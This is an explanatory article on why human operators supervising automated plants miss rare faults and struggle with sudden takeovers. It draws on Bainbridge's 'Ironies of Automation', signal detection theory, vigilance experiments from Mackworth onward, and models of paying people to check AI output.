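# The control-room problem: why people supervising automated systems miss rare faults and struggle to take over suddenly

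## The operator's job and its two demands

Supervisory control is work in which automation runs a process and a person watches it, adjusts its goals and steps in when needed. Operators of chemical plants, refineries, offshore platforms and nuclear power stations do this work from control rooms. For most of a shift they have little to do, but occasionally they must do a great deal within minutes. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, have argued since at least the early 1980s that people are badly suited to both the long monitoring and the sudden intervention.

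The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general orders, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes the operator's relation to a computer in the same way. In the strict sense of the term, the computer "closes the loop": it measures the process, acts on it and measures again without waiting for anyone. The report divides the operator's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from what happened. The control-room problem arises in the monitoring and intervening stages.

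### Inside a control room

In a plant that makes a liquid chemical around the clock, for example, the reactors, pumps, tanks and pipes are outdoors, and the control room is at a safe distance from anything that might burn or explode. Instruments on the equipment measure temperature, pressure, level and flow. An automatic controller keeps one of these measurements near a target, called the setpoint, by adjusting something that affects it, usually a valve. A thermostat controls a home boiler in the same way. A large plant runs many of these control loops at once, and much of the operator's routine work is changing setpoints, starting and stopping equipment, and checking that the loops are working properly.

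A control room generally has at least two or three operators, according to Lundteigen (2026) in *Control Rooms, Alarm and Utility Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They sit at desks with screens, facing large wall displays. One screen can't show everything, so designers arrange the displays in layers, with an overview of the process and the main alarms on top and the details a few clicks below. Field operators work among the equipment and keep in touch by radio. Lundteigen says that what they see, smell and hear has prevented many accidents, which suggests that the screens leave out a lot of important information.

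An alarm is a sound, light or message that calls attention to a condition needing a response. Many measurements have two upper or two lower limits. Lundteigen gives the example of a compressor with a "High" temperature limit that only raises an alarm and a "High-High" limit that causes a trip, which is an automatic shutdown triggered when a measurement crosses a set limit.

Trips handle some of the fastest and worst cases automatically, but they leave operators much to do. A shutdown at the wrong moment can make an upset worse. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that in nuclear plants, electronics start the main emergency systems in extreme conditions, while the operator takes the follow-up actions and manages milder failures entirely. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of a burst tube in a steam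 generator, the vessel where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. The reactor will probably trip by itself, and if it doesn't, the operator trips it. The operator must still work fast through a procedure to isolate the damaged generator by stopping its main feedwater, closing its steam valves and drains, and redirecting the auxiliary supply to the intact generators.

### One night shift

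What follows is an invented shift, simpler than a real one.

An operator starts work at ten in the evening. One of her reactors mixes two liquids that give off heat as they react, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel to carry the heat away. A controller holds the reactor at 80°C by opening or closing the cooling-water valve. The High alarm goes off at 88°C, and the High-High trip shuts off both liquids at 95°C.

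Some time before midnight, dirt begins to collect in a strainer in the cooling-water pipe. Less water gets through, the temperature rises a fraction of a degree, and the controller opens the valve a little further to bring it back to 80°C. This repeats for hours. The valve was 45% open when the shift began; by two o'clock it is 70% open, and at twenty to four it reaches 100%. All that time the overview screen has shown the reactor at 80°C. The operator has looked at it dozens of times, copied the figure into her log and arranged a pump repair for the day shift.

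With the valve wide open, the controller can do nothing more. The temperature climbs slowly at first, then faster, because the liquids react faster as they warm. At four o'clock it passes 88°C and the alarm sounds. The operator has about ten minutes before the trip.

A high temperature reading can have several causes. Too much of one liquid may be flowing in, or the stirrer may have slowed. The thermometer may also be wrong, in which case the reactor is fine and she should leave it alone. She acknowledges the alarm at 4:01 and starts checking. The feeds and stirrer are normal, and a second thermometer agrees with the first. Then she checks the cooling valve's history and sees that it has been opening wider all night. The valve is now fully open but the water flow is low, so something is blocking the pipe. It is 4:05. She can cut the feeds by hand, which is safe but stops production, or send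 a field operator to open a bypass around the strainer, which keeps the plant running if it is opened in time. She radios for the bypass at 4:06. The field operator has it open at 4:08, the extra water takes two minutes to work, and the temperature levels off at 94°C.

Engineers plan the time for this sequence in advance. The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the cause, choose a response and carry it out, and then the process itself needs time to react. Lundteigen compares the total with the "process safety time", the interval between the first upset and the hazardous event it could lead to. In the invented shift, the trip set a stricter deadline, and the steps took all ten minutes, including four for diagnosis. One more alarm from another unit could have made her too late to keep the reactor running. Any of the human steps can go wrong. ARIA (2015), a French government study of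 accidents, groups monitoring errors under perception, interpretation, decision-making and execution.

### Watching and taking over

From ten until four the job demanded vigilance, which means sustained attention to notice rare and unpredictable events. The operator could have noticed a valve at 70% instead of the usual 45%, but the reading was on a display below the overview screen and had no alarm of its own.

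Six hours without any alarm is quieter than many real shifts. When the company Elkem replaced about ten small control rooms at its silicon works in Bremanger, Norway, with a single new one, alarms fell from 5,000 a day to fewer than 140, in figures that Lundteigen takes from the Norwegian engineering press. Even the lower figure comes to roughly one every ten minutes, or 35 in six hours. So the watch in a real plant may be less a matter of staring at silence than of picking the event that matters out of a trickle of others. (When alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them, engineers speak of an alarm flood.)

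At four o'clock the operator faced a takeover, the moment when a person must assume control, or decide on action, in place of the automation. How hard this is depends heavily on what is usually called situation awareness, which means knowing the system's current state, what it means and what is likely to happen next. At half past three the operator knew that the reactor was at 80°C but not that the valve was almost fully open. She therefore could not tell that the cooling system was near its limit, or that the temperature would start to rise in ten minutes. She was out of the loop, meaning that she lacked a current understanding of the process because automation had been running it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) identifies monitoring and takeover as the two tasks that automation leaves to the operator.

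If she had worked the cooling valve by hand, she would have had to keep opening it further, and by midnight she would probably have asked why. She would already have had the diagnosis by the time the valve reached its limit. But a person busy with one valve has less attention for the rest of the plant, and may also overshoot with the valve. Automation frees the operator's attention but removes a reason to direct it at this reactor. Nobody can tell which effect is larger by reasoning alone.

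The controller in this story worked as designed, but in conditions it was not designed for. Some researchers call that an automation failure, while others reserve the term for automation that stops or makes an error. The definition affects what an experiment measures, because a controller that stops is likely to be easier to notice than one that keeps working.

### How the job arose

Sheridan, in *Automation*, dates the start of automation to roughly the 1940s and says cheap computers spurred it on in the 1960s and 1970s. The main processing platform at the Ekofisk field in the North Sea represents an intermediate stage. It started up in 1974 with a control room built on proven ideas from the 1960s. Tubes of compressed air connected the instruments outside to the panels, where operators adjusted air-driven controllers by hand. The panels were in different parts of the room, so when alarms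 sounded, somebody had to move quickly between them.

Computerised "distributed control systems" arrived in the late 1970s. *Advanced Control Unleashed*, a book on process control, recounts that in many plants they brought control together in a few rooms and replaced the panels with keyboards and monitors. Ekofisk moved its control room to a new platform in 1997–98 and equipped it with operator screens and wall displays. Later it became possible to put the control room off site. The oil company Aker BP ran its Ivar Aasen platform from offices in Trondheim until 2024, when it decided to move control back offshore.

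American nuclear plants have changed much less. In *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Boring (2023) describes a way of operating that has stayed largely the same since commercial nuclear power began. Even in newer plants with digital screens, much of the control remains manual. Operators alternate between watching and acting. The supervisor reads out a step of the procedure, the operator repeats it, and the supervisor confirms that the operator has understood. The degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does, is lower for these crews than for the chemical operator in the invented shift, so evidence about them applies only partly to people who do nothing but supervise.

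New reactor designs would close that gap. Boring expects the operator's role to go from "monitoring + control" to "monitoring", with one crew or even one person looking after several reactors, possibly from a distance. He calls his list of expected changes speculative, but says many of them have already happened in process industries outside nuclear power. For microreactors, which are small and transportable, Agarwal (2025) foresees "little to no on-site staff" in *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, say in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that automation can already produce periods of low engagement followed by sudden spikes in mental demand. They expect this pattern to grow stronger in advanced reactors, but this is informed professional judgement, and they give no measurements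 to support it. Operating experience also does not yet provide reliable data to support the hope that more automation and built-in safety will let small reactors run with fewer operators, as the Swedish nuclear regulator, SSM, acknowledges in *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026).

### A claim that evidence could refute

Researchers can test whether people detect fewer faults, and recover from them less well, when supervising a system than when controlling it themselves. The broader claim that people are bad at monitoring is too vague to test.

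To test this claim, researchers could have one group run a process by hand while a similar group supervises automation of the same process, with the same faults. They would count the faults each group noticed and time how long it took to notice them. To measure recovery, they would record the time to the right action, any wrong actions before it, and how far the process strayed. If the supervisors notice as many faults as the manual group, and as quickly, the first half of the claim is false. The second half could be true or false regardless, because an operator with a good alarm may detect a fault at once and still handle it badly.

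The claim can be true even if automation makes plants safer. Suppose that a manually operated plant has 100 upsets a year and its operators mishandle 5% of them. Automation then cuts the upsets to 10, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10% of those. Operators are now twice as likely to fail at a takeover, yet mishandled upsets have fallen from five a year to one. Accident totals alone therefore cannot confirm or refute the claim.

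The clean comparison is hard to make in a working plant. Sheridan and Hennessy described three ways of studying the job. Researchers can observe real operations, but experimental control is impracticable there. They can force malfunctions in large simulators, but these require considerable money and training. Small laboratory tasks are simpler to run, but may omit some condition that matters in a plant. The workshop found "serious controversy" over which strategy to use, and no established procedure for checking results against performance in actual systems. It also concluded that experienced participants were essential.

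The evidence conflicts, especially between studies of laboratory novices and studies of professional crews. Training and teamwork may protect professionals from a weakness that novices show, or the laboratory tasks may exaggerate that weakness. Crews in simulators also know that the session will probably contain a fault, so they may never face the six quiet hours.

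## Arguments from theory

Six uneventful hours of monitoring are hard to reproduce in an experiment, and much of the case against human monitoring began as theoretical argument. The best-known version is Bainbridge's five-page journal paper, which reports no new experiment. Separate calculations about rare signals, how often to look, and pay lead to part of the same conclusion.

### Bainbridge's four steps

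Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate whatever he can and leave them the tasks he "cannot think how to automate". If designers automate what they understand well enough to specify, it nearly follows that the situations left to people will tend to be the ones nobody understood. Takeovers may therefore go badly partly because the cases are hard, regardless of how automation has affected the operator.

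Her first step concerns manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make very few adjustments and the process settles quickly. Beginners make it swing around the target. Skill fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner. He also has a problem of interpretation: if the temperature swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was too large. Bainbridge cites studies for the difference between beginners and experts, but none for how fast process operators lose the skill. The step is empirical, and it predicts that people who regularly run the plant by hand will take over better than equally trained colleagues who only watch. (She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual at night unless management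 was present.)

*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formal version of this step, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. A person works a share h of all cases without relying on an AI system, and the AI fails in a share π of cases. The person's skill grows at rate φ when they work a case in which the AI fails, and decays at rate γ in the cases left to the AI. Skill holds steady when h = γ/(φπ + γ). If φ is ten times γ, the person must work half of all cases to maintain their skill when the AI fails one time in ten, 91% when it fails one time in 100, and 99% when it fails one time in 1,000.

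Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that operators learn only from failures. If they learn even a tenth as much from working an ordinary case, the required share rises only from about a third to a half as failures become rarer. Operators surely learn something from running a plant by hand on an uneventful day, so this second assumption probably fits control rooms better.

The second step is that an operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to invent a response, which requires understanding how the process behaves. Bainbridge makes two empirical claims: people retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice is therefore not enough. The first people to supervise an automated plant are often its former manual operators, and she worries that their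 successors will lack their skills. If she is right, takeovers should get worse as the first generation retires, even if the equipment stays the same, though better training over the same years could hide the effect.

Third, an operator needs a picture of what the plant is doing now. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists of predictions and decisions that the operator has already worked out, rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. She remarks that manual operators may arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. This is only indirect evidence of how long the picture takes to form, because nobody timed it, and someone about to run a whole plant by hand may need a fuller picture than someone answering a single alarm. The argument still leads to a clear prediction that people who must act at once will decide on little information, and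 that even a short period to look around should improve their decisions.

The last step in Bainbridge's argument concerns monitoring. She relies on Norman Mackworth's wartime and post-war vigilance studies for her claim that when almost nothing happens, even a motivated person cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Alarms must therefore do the monitoring, which leaves open who will notice when the alarms fail.

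If engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check those decisions by repeating them in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why it would be good enough to assess them.

This is a good argument, but it proves less than it first seems to, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. No operator could calculate the ideal position of a cooling valve every second, but anyone can see that a fully open valve can't provide more cooling. The argument holds where the only way to check a decision is to make it again, and where the operator has no independent sign of whether the process is going well. It implies that people will do worst with errors buried in the computer's reasoning and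 better with errors that show in the plant. However, Bainbridge points out that a controller may hide a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control, as the controller in the invented night shift did with the blocked strainer.

Two aviation studies she cites complicate her case. In one, overall control was better by hand when there was only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In the other, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but planning more in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. So when a person is busy, the relief from work may matter more than the loss of involvement.

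### Processes that can stop and processes that cannot

How much these problems matter depends on what happens if the operator gives up. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown. The invented reactor roughly fits this case, because if the bypass had opened too late, the reactor would have tripped and the plant would have lost some production. Bainbridge gives an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that can't simply be stopped, so a person or a machine must keep it stable.

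Whether an operator can take over also depends on how quickly the failure develops. An operator can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while he works out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the system must respond automatically, and Bainbridge says that if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For speeds in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. That requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator and confidence that the training covers every category of failure.

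In some plants, stopping the main process leaves urgent work to do. After a steam generator tube bursts, for example, the reactor shuts down, but the crew must still isolate the damaged generator. Her argument predicts the worst trouble in cases like this and in those where the process can't be stopped. It gives little reason for concern about a plant that can shut itself down safely and wait.

### Why an ideal observer misses rare faults

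Signal detection theory explains why even an operator who is fully alert, remembers everything and never tires may miss most rare faults.

The theory assumes that the observer reduces the noisy evidence in each case to one number. When there is no fault, the numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When there is a fault, they follow the same curve centred on a higher value, d′ (read "d-prime"). This distance measures how well the observer can tell faults from normal cases. A d′ of 3 is good because the curves overlap only in their tails. The observer reports a fault whenever the number exceeds a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more faults but also causes more false alarms.

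If a share p of cases are faults, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the cutoff with the lowest average cost is:

cutoff = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)]

Rare faults push the cutoff up, and costly misses pull it down. With d′ = 3 throughout, the formula gives these results:

| How common faults are | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best cutoff | Faults caught | False alarms per fault caught |
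|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 1.5 | 93% | 0.07 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 3.8 | 21% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 2.3 | 77% | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 times | 1.5 | 93% | About 70 |

The drop in detection from 93% to 21% greatly reduces total errors, so it need not be a sign of negligence. In a million cases with 1,000 faults, an observer who kept the cutoff at 1.5 would miss only 67 faults but raise almost 67,000 false alarms. The ideal observer, with a cutoff of 3.8, would miss 789 faults and raise about 72 false alarms, for a total of 861 errors. An observer who never reported a fault would make 1,000 errors, so if all errors matter equally, watching for rare faults is only slightly better than ignoring them.

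In a plant, a miss may well be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The ideal operator should then catch 93% of faults again, but she must investigate about 70 false alarms for each fault she finds.

All of this follows logically from the bell curves and the costs. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people have a d′ of 3 or move their cutoff as the formula recommends. A count of misses alone can't show why misses rose, so false alarms have to be counted too. If false alarms fell as misses rose, the observers may only have become more cautious about reporting faults. If false alarms did not fall, the observers have become worse at telling faults from normal readings.

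A fresh observer who knows how rare faults are should also detect a smaller share of them from the first minute. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time on watch. People may tire, or they may learn during the session that faults are rarer than they had assumed and raise their cutoff for reporting one.

### How often a perfect monitor looks

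Signal detection theory assumes that the observer is looking at the right reading, but nobody can watch dozens of readings continuously. In the 1960s John Senders, who studied human monitoring, applied a theorem from communications engineering to instrument panels. If a reading never fluctuates faster than W cycles an hour, 2W evenly spaced looks an hour are enough to follow it. A temperature whose fastest full cycle takes twenty minutes therefore needs a look only every ten minutes, and extra looks would take attention from something else.

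Suppose an operator checks a reading every ten minutes because it normally changes slowly. If a fault appears on that reading at a random moment and disappears after two minutes, even an operator who never makes a mistake will miss it 80% of the time. Checking every two minutes would catch every such fault, but if each check takes three seconds, checking just forty readings that often would take all of the operator's time.

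Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove that the operator was complacent. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. To show it, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal monitor would check the system and then show that the operator checked less often, for example by recording eye movements.

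That standard is hard to meet because the optimal rate depends on how fast readings change, how reliable the automation is and how much harm a miss does. Researchers can fix these values in a laboratory, but a plant's engineers may know them only roughly. Still, not every miss is excusable under the sampling argument. In the invented night shift, the valve crept open for more than five hours, and an operator who checked it once an hour would have caught it. A good monitor can be expected to miss brief faults, but someone who misses slow ones is looking too rarely or in the wrong place.

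### The price of checking

An operator who must investigate 70 false alarms per fault needs an incentive to keep checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that this incentive becomes more expensive to provide as automation improves. They study people who check the output of AI systems, and call the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, present a more general model and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

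In the general model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort level e from 0 (accepting everything) to 1 (checking fully). If there is an error, she catches it with probability q(e), and her effort has disutility c(e). The employer can't see her effort, only whether the final answer is right, which happens with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Suppose the employer pays R for each correct answer. Effort changes the answer only when the AI was wrong, so the return on effort shrinks in proportion to p. Yin and colleagues use the simple functions q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2 for illustration. With these, the worker does best by choosing e = Rp, and an employer who wants an effort of 0.8 must pay R = 0.8/p:

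| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Cost of the effort to the worker | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 0.32 | About 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 0.32 | About 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 0.32 | About 1,000,000 |

The work is equally tiring in every row, but how often it affects the worker's pay varies. Yin and colleagues also prove that more sophisticated pay rules have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy. The minimum they derive for such rules grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p, but still without limit.

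The mathematics is sound given its assumptions, but the result depends heavily on one of them, that pay never falls below zero. If the worker instead received a fixed wage and paid a fine of 800 for every missed error, with an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases, the worker would again choose an effort of 0.8. But the fines would average only 0.16 a case, and a wage of 0.48 would cover both the fines and the effort. Control-room operators face something like a fine, since they can lose their jobs or their lives if they miss a fault, and they don't earn a bonus for each correct reading. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in a partly AI-written summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the payment model can't establish.

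Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the real cases and paying workers a bonus for each one they catch. Effort then depends on the bonus and on how often the employer plants errors, and no longer on p, the AI's true error rate. Bainbridge had warned against a similar idea, artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. The payment model leaves out this loss of trust because its workers know the AI's true error rate and calculate how much effort to make.

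There is some evidence that effort falls as the argument predicts. In an online fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly (*Human-AI collaboration*).

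Less effort per case is not necessarily a mistake, however. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited capacity among many projects. As the AI improves, she spends less effort on each project and completes more of them, and total performance rises as long as she judges the AI's ability correctly. If she overrates it, she reduces her effort too much, and a better AI can make the combined result worse. Employers may also give something up to keep people engaged. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) analyse an employer who weighs an AI's better-aligned choices against the need to motivate a person to learn. As with complacency, researchers can conclude little from a fall in checking until they know how much checking the system needed.

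### What operators add

Each of these arguments measures a person against a standard, such as a practised expert or an ideal observer. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to measuring people this way. They trace this to Paul Fitts, a founder of the field, who in 1951 proposed sorting functions by whether people or machines perform them better. On that view, variation in how people work is a defect, and training, procedures and automation are meant to remove it.

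Hollnagel and Dekker call the same variation "an indispensable asset". Designers plan for the job as they imagine it, but the real job always differs, so people have to adapt. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart bypass. The display as supplied didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation they reassigned and relabelled channels and opened a particular window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite evidence that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it in situations its writers didn't foresee.

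This is a serious objection to measuring operators by the faults they miss, because that count leaves out the upsets they prevented through small adjustments nobody asked for. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people miss rare faults and struggle to take over suddenly, because an operator can be indispensable to a plant and still fail to notice a valve slowly opening at night. The anaesthetic teams were also busy, hands-on and aware of what they needed to see, which is close to the opposite of being out of the loop. Hollnagel and Dekker also give no figures for how often improvisation helps or does harm.

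If their view is right, crews free to depart from a procedure should outperform crews who follow it strictly when the procedure doesn't fit the fault, but not when it does. This could be tested in simulators. Bainbridge would probably have expected the same result. She thought it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lacked.

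## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring goes back to experiments with a one-handed clock. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to care, they missed more signals as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research written with tank crews in mind.

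### Mackworth's clock

Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Shalev gives twelve skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half-hour. Both are right if ten minutes without skips followed each batch of twelve, in which case about one movement in 150 was a signal. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

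In the two-hour watch, people missed about 16% of the skips in the first half-hour, then 26%, 27% and 28% in the next three. Each half-hour had twelve skips, so the average person missed about two in the first and three in each of the others. Shalev calls the decline drastic and concludes that keeping up performance for long periods is "beyond human capacity". The National Academies describe a loss of about 10% after half an hour and a more gradual decline after that.

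People in their fourth half-hour still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals, so Bainbridge's claim that effective watching is impossible beyond half an hour is too strong for these figures. Missing a quarter may still be unacceptable if each miss lets a submarine pass undetected. Performance fell early and then nearly levelled off, so the clock test gives no reason to expect a collapse in the fifth or sixth hour of a night shift.

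Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, found much the same pattern when he pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to eye fatigue. Mackworth's pointer moved, so eye fatigue may explain part of his result.

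Teichner harshly criticized the studies he pooled. None met his original standards, so he lowered them. Researchers rarely measured how well a fresh observer could see the signal, and in some studies people detected far more signals during the watch than in the test before it. Most participants had little practice and served in only one or two sessions. Two studies of practice found that it cut misses considerably. Teichner suspected that motivation falls with repetition, but his evidence was his own experience as a participant. An operator with ten years in the same control room has had far more practice and repetition than these participants, and the experiments can't show whether the benefit of practice outweighs any loss of motivation.

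A half-hour break completely reversed the decline, and a telephone message urging people to try harder did so at least briefly. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that Mackworth found no benefit from simply urging people to be especially attentive. The message may therefore have helped more by interrupting people than by encouraging them.

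### Seeing less or reporting less

Klein and Feltmate trace a dispute that began in 1963 and continues today over whether people on watch become less sensitive to signals (a lower d′) or more cautious about reporting them (a higher cutoff).

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory had people watch a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and report the slightly brighter flashes. Sensitivity (d′) did not fall over time, but people grew more reluctant to report doubtful signals. Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity did fall when people had to detect brief pauses in the movement of a clock hand. To reconcile these results, Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that people lose sensitivity only when events come quickly and they must compare each one with their memory of an earlier one.

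He tested this with sounds. Some people listened for a tone hidden in bursts of noise, and others for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones, which required them to remember the normal loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Correct reports and false alarms fell in all four conditions, as one would expect if people became more cautious. Only the people comparing loudness at the faster rate also lost sensitivity.

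The operator on the invented night shift would have had to compare a valve at 70% with a remembered 45%, but the reading changed over hours. Parasuraman's rule suggests that such an operator is more likely to dismiss a doubtful reading than to lose the ability to see it. This extrapolates from his results, because even his slower sounds came every four seconds.

A much larger analysis by Judi See and colleagues (1995) seemed to overturn his rule. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in most of the conditions. The average drop was 0.73 of the standard deviation left unexplained in each experiment, and the median was 0.55. They concluded that the loss was much more common than researchers had thought, though it still depended on the task. When people compared physical signals from memory, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest event rates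 and about 1.0 at the fastest.

David Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many experiments use tasks too easy to measure sensitivity properly. Suppose sensitivity, measured as d′, stays at 3 while observers become more cautious about reporting a signal, and their detections fall from 90% to 75%. Their false alarms then fall from about 43 to 10 per 1,000 ordinary events, so a researcher can see that they have become more cautious. In an easier task with a d′ of 4.5, the same drop in detections comes with a fall in false alarms from about 0.6 to less than 0.1 per 1,000. The researcher will probably count no false alarms in either period, and will mistake the added caution for a loss of sensitivity.

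Thomson's team asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals, and included some animals without four legs to produce more false alarms. In an analysis of only the targets and these decoys, people became more cautious about responding but no worse at telling the two apart. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree. The task also used words, which makes it very different from monitoring a gauge.

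Besides becoming more cautious or less sensitive, an observer may stop paying attention for a while. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) tested for these lapses by varying the strength of the signal, since a person who isn't paying attention will miss even an obvious one. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses. But when another team applied the method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

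Growing caution is the best-supported of these explanations. Some loss of sensitivity in fast, demanding tasks is still likely, but the 1995 average probably overstates it. Lapses of attention may matter most in a control room, because encouraging operators to report doubtful readings might offset their caution but wouldn't help someone who missed a reading while thinking about something else.

### Bored, worn out or better informed

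People may become cautious or stop attending because they learn how rare the signals are. In 1978 Angus Craig examined 30 published studies and found that people tended to report too many signals at first, then brought their reports into line with the true number. Teichner noted that signals are usually much more frequent in the short practice session than in the test. Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore be people unlearning a false impression they got in practice. Experienced operators should start a shift with more realistic expectations, so they may decline less during it but miss more signals from the beginning.

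Boredom is another possible explanation, since a dull task demands too little of people and their minds wander. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched Mackworth's clock while also responding to occasional flashes of light. They detected fewer signals and responded more slowly as time passed, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. Such a short pause seems more likely to bring back a wandering mind than to relieve serious exhaustion.

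In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that continuous watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. People rate these apparently easy tasks as demanding and feel more stressed afterwards, and blood flow in the brain declines as they detect fewer signals. The effort ratings don't prove that effort causes the misses, since people may also find it hard work to stay interested in something dull.

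In experiments that vary the pace of events, people detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. The National Academies report that people also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which deprives them of short rests between events. A faster stream provides more stimulation, so lack of stimulation doesn't seem to be the whole problem.

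More complicated displays gave conflicting results. Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Adams's displays are more like a control room than a single pointer is, so for operators the overall number of misses may matter more than how it changes with time on watch. Klein and Feltmate doubt that one explanation will ever cover all of these findings, and the results on pace and interruptions alone support their doubt.

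### Watching automation while doing something else

In the clock test, the person is the only detector and has nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh came closer to a control-room operator's situation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Twenty-four non-pilot volunteers worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand, while automation corrected most of the faults that appeared on a set of engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch the rest, which counted as "automation failures" in this experiment.

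The automation corrected the same share of faults throughout for some volunteers, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. People caught about 82% of the uncorrected faults when reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch and did well in both conditions.

Workload alone can't explain the gap between 82% and 33%, because both groups had the same manual tasks. People seem to have looked elsewhere because the automation performed steadily and they had other tasks competing for their attention. It is harder to say whether they were complacent in the strict sense, since, as Moray and Inagaki argued, that depends on how often an optimal monitor would have looked at the gauges.

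Even at its best, the automation left one fault in eight uncorrected, far more than a plant would tolerate. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made failures much rarer, with only one in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss it if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, and if they had other tasks. This design was more realistic but gave less precise results, since each person could provide only one hit or one miss.

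Some researchers have tested whether certain people are more prone to complacency than others. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored automation during two 40-minute sessions while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored above the median on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring, but they were also worse at tracking, where they had no automation to rely on. Their questionnaire scores correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The questionnaire may therefore identify people who are inattentive in general.

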